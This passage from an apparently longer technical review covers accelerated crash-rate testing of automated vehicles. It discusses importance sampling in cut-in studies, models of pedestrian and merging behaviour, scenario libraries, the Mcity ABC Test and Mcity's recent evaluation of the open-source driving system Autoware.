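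The search takes the same number of runs whatever precision the tester wants, so it makes up a smaller share of the total when the tester wants a more precise answer. At 95 percent confidence and a relative half-width of 0.1, the final stage would take about 73,000 runs, and the speed-up including the search would be about 5,300. But a manufacturer who changes the software may have to repeat the search. Even a speed-up of 1,700 is far above the 2 to 20 times that O'Kelly and Sinha report in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* for adaptive importance sampling on a complete driving system.

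The piecewise model accounts for only part of the rise from 106 in the thesis to 7,000, because the single curve also did far better in the newer experiment, at about 4,500 before the search. In a like-for-like comparison, the piecewise model reduced the number of runs from 12,320 to 7,840.

### A ninefold disagreement

Part of that rise comes from the crash probability itself. The naive run count in the thesis implies about 6.7 crashes per million closing cut-ins. The estimate in the piecewise studies, from the same recordings, is 0.74 per million, about nine times lower. Those studies contain no comment on the difference.

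*Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* reports similar crash estimates from the single-curve and piecewise versions. This rules out the better fit as the explanation only if each version used its own curve for natural driving as well as for the tests. Huang and colleagues probably did this, since they list separate fits, with 4 and 18 parameters.

The test vehicle may have changed instead. The conference paper says only that it has adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, and cites a textbook. Neither piecewise paper gives a braking limit or a threshold, and in both, the part whose heading promises a description of the automated vehicle describes the human driving data. A vehicle that braked harder than 8 m/s², or started braking earlier, would crash less often, but the published settings are not enough to tell whether that accounts for a factor of nine.

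At one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles, the thesis figure works out to a crash about every 1.1 million miles, and the later one to a crash about every 10 million. Zhao and colleagues quote 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States, or one every 5 to 12 million miles at the 2013 mileage. The comparison is rough, because the American figure includes sideswipes and leaves out unreported crashes, and the simulated vehicle can't steer out of the way. Still, the automated vehicle would look several times worse than human drivers on the first estimate and about as good on the second, even though each estimate has a nominal margin of error of only 20 percent.

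## Extensions to more complex traffic and to real vehicles

From 2017 the work continued at several universities. Peng stayed at Michigan and turned to pedestrians, merging traffic and test tracks. Zhao moved to Carnegie Mellon University and Lam to Columbia, and together they worked on testing vehicles whose software the tester can't see. A separate Michigan group around Shuo Feng and Henry Liu, a professor of civil engineering, studied longer drives among many vehicles.

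### Variables that depend on one another

The cut-in studies sampled the range and the time to collision independently. In *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic*, Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017) instead fitted the speed and the reciprocals of the range and the time to collision jointly, using a weighted sum of nine three-dimensional Gaussian distributions.

Such a model has 89 adjustable parameters, compared with 18 for the piecewise model, and the cross-entropy method would need large batches of tests to tune them. Huang and colleagues instead learned which cut-ins cause a crash. They assumed that if one cut-in ends in a crash, so does any other with a lower speed, a shorter range and a shorter time to collision. If a test is safe, all milder cut-ins are therefore safe too, and the remaining region should contain all the crashes. They split that region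 into simple pieces, found the most probable point in each, and centred copies of the nine curves there. The number of pieces can grow as 3ⁿ, where n is the number of safe tests along the region's edge, so ten such tests can produce 59,049 pieces.

After a million runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the crash probability was 1.02 to 1.97 in a million. Huang and colleagues calculated that naive Monte Carlo would need 25.6 million runs for similar precision, about 25 times as many. They give the estimate as 1.15 in a million, but the interval is centred on 1.5, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. If 1.15 is right, the speed-up would be nearer 20. The precision is about the same as the group's usual standard, which the piecewise version reached in 31,840 runs, including its search, so allowing for dependence made the method much less efficient.

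This may be partly because the assumption about milder cut-ins is wrong for the range. At a fixed time to collision, a shorter range means a lower closing speed. With one second left at 30 metres, the closing speed is 30 m/s, and avoiding a crash requires braking at 15 m/s², which is beyond an ordinary car. At 10 metres, also with one second left, it requires only 5 m/s². The learning step can therefore mark cut-ins as safe when they do cause crashes. The estimate remains unbiased, but the tests rarely produce those crashes, and the ones that occur carry large weights.

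### Road users who react

The original models, in which the human driver never responds to the automated vehicle, poorly describe a pedestrian deciding whether to step into the road. Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, collected 2,973 crossing events with sensors on Ann Arbor buses. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to these events and used it to simulate pedestrians who react to an oncoming vehicle.

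Wang, Peng and Zhao later combined importance sampling with reachability analysis for automated vehicles at pedestrian crossings, in a paper cited by *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022). Reachability analysis calculates which states the road users can physically reach, so it can identify pedestrians who step out too late for any vehicle to stop, and those so far ahead that the vehicle needn't respond. Testers don't need to simulate either kind because the outcome is already known. A real-world crash rate still has to include the unavoidable crashes, but testers can calculate their share from the pedestrian model.

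Merging is harder, because each driver's choice depends on what the other seems likely to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including Peng, modelled the other driver with level-k game theory in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021). A level-1 driver assumes that others follow a simple fixed rule, a level-2 driver assumes that others are level-1, and so on. The simulated drivers also differ in how much weight they give to others' interests. After each round of tests, a statistical model of the results so far helps to choose the next cases.

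In highway merging, this method exposed more types of failure in the tested vehicle than other methods did. But it is closer to a search for weaknesses than to accelerated evaluation. Estimating a crash rate from those failures would require knowing how common each kind of driver is on real roads.

### Vehicles whose software is unknown

The cut-in searches required only running the vehicle and checking whether it crashed, so in principle they work even when the vehicle's software is secret. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which Lam and Zhao co-wrote, shows that this approach can fail badly when a vehicle has two unrelated ways of crashing. If the search finds only one, the accelerated tests concentrate on it and almost never produce the other.

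They prove this with a simple example. Let X be a standard Gaussian variable describing a driver's behaviour, and suppose the vehicle crashes if X is above 4 or below −3. The true crash probability is about 1.4 in a thousand, nearly all of it from values below −3. A tester who knows only about the crashes above 4 draws samples from a Gaussian centred on 4. After about 185 runs, the estimate appears to meet the group's usual standard of precision, but it is about 3.2 in 100,000, 44 times too low.

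The estimate is still unbiased in theory. But a crash from the lower side, which requires a draw below −3, now occurs about once in 800 billion runs, compared with about once in 740 under naive testing. When such a draw does occur, its weight is at least 485 million. Until then, the weights look well behaved and the confidence interval is narrow.

Arief and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated example with two separate failure regions. A cross-entropy search with a single Gaussian found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about half, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5 percent. A search with two Gaussians did well, but a tester doesn't know beforehand how many Gaussians are needed. Multilevel splitting, an alternative to importance sampling that repeatedly restarts from the runs closest to failure, gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too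 low.

They estimate an upper bound instead. They first run a batch of tests, chosen by any search method, and record which ones crash. As in the joint-distribution paper, they assume that making a crash-causing input more extreme never makes it safe. They can therefore treat any input milder than one that tested safe as safe too, and they count all other inputs as possible crashes. If the search misses a type of failure, the bound becomes looser, whereas the earlier approach would have given an estimate that was too low.

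The remaining region has a jagged boundary with many corners, and each corner needs its own sampling distribution. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to learn a smoother boundary. They adjust the network's threshold until every input it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared area, so the smoother region still contains all the crashes. They then use an optimiser to find the most probable points in this region, and estimate the region's total probability by importance sampling around those points.

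They tried this on a 60-second car-following simulation in which the lead vehicle received 15 random inputs, one every four seconds. The automated vehicle used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. Naive Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. In one setting, the network reduced the number of sampling curves from 5,644 to 42. Arief and colleagues estimate that their method would take about 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability is below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for naive Monte Carlo.

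An upper bound on the crash rate is enough for a regulator if it is below the permitted rate. If it is higher, the vehicle may be dangerous or the bound may be loose. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) similarly objects that having only an upper bound, and only under certain conditions, could limit practical use.

The conditions are restrictive. Arief and colleagues say their car-following case only comes close to satisfying the assumption about extremes. In the crash Zhao described, where the lead vehicle's speed kept changing, a burst of acceleration could help cause the crash or prevent it, depending on its timing, so more extreme acceleration isn't always more dangerous.

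### Long drives among many vehicles

Each of the group's car-following runs uses up to 118 random draws. A ten-minute drive among 20 vehicles would use 40,000 if each vehicle needed a new draw every 0.3 seconds.

Every altered draw adds noise to the likelihood ratio, even one that has nothing to do with the eventual crash. Shifting an irrelevant Gaussian draw by b standard deviations multiplies E\*[I L²], which determines how many runs the test needs, by e^(b²). A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies it by 1.28, and a hundred such shifts multiply it by about 72 billion. Testers therefore have to alter only the few draws that affect whether a crash occurs.

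Feng, Liu and their colleagues began with scenario libraries, which are sets of test cases selected in advance. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) ranks each case x by its criticality, which combines how challenging the case is with how often it occurs:

V(x) = P(S|x) P(x).

P(x) is the probability of the case in natural driving, and P(S|x) is the probability that a stand-in model of an automated vehicle crashes in it. Testers mostly sample cases from the library in proportion to V. If the stand-in crashed in exactly the same cases as the real vehicle, the distribution proportional to V would be the zero-variance distribution.

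In Part II, Feng and colleagues applied the method to three situations:

| Situation | Naive simulations | Library simulations | Speed-up factor (simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 |
| Highway exit | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 |
| Car-following | 18.75 million | 50 | 375,000 |

The highway-exit test measured how often the vehicle missed its exit, not how often it crashed. The cut-in test used Safety Pilot data provided by Zhao and the simulated vehicle from Zhao's own cut-in study. Its naive count implies roughly one crash per 2,300 cut-ins, dozens of times the rate Zhao and colleagues found. Feng and colleagues grouped the cut-ins into coarse cells and defined a crash as any range below a set distance, which they list as one metre. These choices may explain part of the difference.

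For car-following, the lead vehicle chooses one of 31 accelerations every second for 30 seconds, which gives far too many sequences to list. The danger at any moment, however, depends only on the lead vehicle's speed, the distance between the vehicles and how fast that distance is changing, which together give 45,885 possible states. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates through repeated trials, to learn for each state how likely each acceleration is to lead to a crash with the stand-in vehicle. This took about 20 minutes on a workstation.

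In the tests, the probability that the lead vehicle uses a given acceleration is usually proportional to that likelihood times the acceleration's natural probability. For example, when the lead vehicle is 6 metres ahead at 38 m/s and the gap is closing at 2 m/s, it is most likely to brake at 3.4 m/s². It is less likely to brake at the maximum of 4 m/s² because real drivers brake that hard less often.

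These large gains depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the vehicle under test, and Feng and colleagues consider this the main reason the speed-ups vary so much. A poor match can also hide a type of failure. In the cut-in study, the library contained 184 of 3,420 cells, and only 5 percent of the tests, or two or three out of 51, went to the more than 3,200 others. A vehicle that crashed in some of those other cells could easily get a low estimate with a narrow confidence interval, as in Arief and colleagues' example. The comparison with naive testing rules this out for the simulated vehicle, but nobody could run that comparison on a real one.

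Feng and colleagues wrote that simulating a city street with hundreds of vehicles would need further improvements. The Michigan group's next step was dense reinforcement learning. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and teach a program little about crashes, so the group removed them from the training data and kept the dangerous ones. The trained simulated drivers behave naturally until a dangerous moment arises, and only then choose risky manoeuvres more often than real drivers would. This leaves most of the random draws unchanged and keeps the likelihood ratio manageable. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the university's announcement, reports a 99.99 percent reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost.

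### Peng's track test

Peng (2019), in *Mcity ABC Test*, proposed a safety test for real vehicles to take before they drive on public roads. ABC stands for accelerated evaluation, behaviour competence and corner cases. Accelerated evaluation would cover car-following, lane changes and left turns, which feature in seven of the ten most common crash situations. Behaviour competence would check a wide range of ordinary situations, and corner cases would test the vehicle at its limits.

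Peng wanted the whole test to take place on a track, because developers guard their simulation software and use incompatible systems. But a track can't provide thousands of runs. Peng's example uses 30 cut-ins per vehicle, while the piecewise method needed 7,840 simulated cut-ins even after its search. At that efficiency, a track test can be used to score a vehicle but not to measure its crash rate to within 20 percent.

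Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, explains how to make such a score fair when the cases are random. Every vehicle gets the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases, but developers don't know the exact cases in advance. Peng set the boundaries between difficulty levels using reaction times and the recorded braking of 107 drivers, whose deceleration stayed below 0.23g in 99 percent of cases, below 0.41g in 99.9 percent and below 0.65g in 99.99 percent. A case is impossible if avoiding a crash takes more than 0.65g after a 0.2-second delay. The boundary between hard and moderate is 0.41g after 0.4 seconds, and the boundary between moderate and easy is 0.23g after 0.6 seconds.

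Under these rules, a cut-in at a closing speed of 10 m/s counts as impossible at ranges below about 10 metres, hard from 10 to 16 metres, moderate from 16 to 28 metres, and easy at longer ranges.

Peng also wanted to score "roadmanship", meaning how closely a vehicle's behaviour resembles normal human driving. In 2,000 left turns recorded at one intersection, no driver accepted a gap shorter than 3 seconds and every driver accepted one longer than 7.5 seconds. An automated vehicle that waits for much longer gaps may be safe but holds up traffic. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) describes two later projects that developed the measurement further with data from left turns and roundabouts.

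Peng's published work includes no full demonstration of the ABC Test. In January 2019, according to The University Record, Mcity planned to start with the three accelerated evaluation behaviours and 16 scenarios for low-speed shuttles, and still needed funding to prove the concept. The 2020 paper deals mainly with behaviour competence. It describes how Mcity ran cases with three of its own vehicles, using precise satellite positioning and a radio link to make them meet at the right moment, but gives no scores. Peng wrote that Mcity still intended to demonstrate the test.

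### Mcity's current test

By December 2023 Liu was director of Mcity and was presenting the new Mcity Safety Assessment Program in *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2023). Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), who thank "the late Prof. Huei Peng" in their acknowledgements, set out a two-part test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The first part checks basic skills in set situations, much as Peng's behaviour competence test did. The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate over whole trips. Unlike Peng's plan, it relies mainly on simulation.

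In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They argue that standards such as ISO 26262 and UL 4600 focus on the vehicle's own systems and on predetermined scenarios, and so can't show how often a vehicle would crash in traffic.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills tests. It had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases or 40 car-following cases, the two situations that Peng's group studied most. But it collided in 79 percent of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, 71 percent where an oncoming vehicle encroached on its lane, and 56 percent where another vehicle turned left. Good results in car-following and cut-ins therefore do not show that a vehicle will do well in other situations. Autoware also overreacted to 81 percent of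 the cut-ins, which Peng would have counted against its roadmanship.

To estimate the crash rate, Liu and colleagues simulated the Mcity test site, including its roundabouts and junctions. They compared the simulated human traffic with crash records, which had not been done for the original driver models. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to Michigan's recorded rate of 3.00. This is good evidence that the overall rate is realistic, but not that people would treat an automated vehicle as they treat one another.

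In this traffic, Autoware crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also showed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which its developers then fixed. On the physical track, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving passed both skills tests it took, one involving another vehicle and one involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Liu and colleagues also tested a Lincoln with Autoware on the track. They ran the track tests to show that the procedure works on real vehicles, not to assess the vehicles fully.

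Autoware crashes so often that estimating its crash rate hardly requires accelerated testing. Naive simulation would take about 14,000 miles to produce the 41 crashes needed for the group's usual precision.
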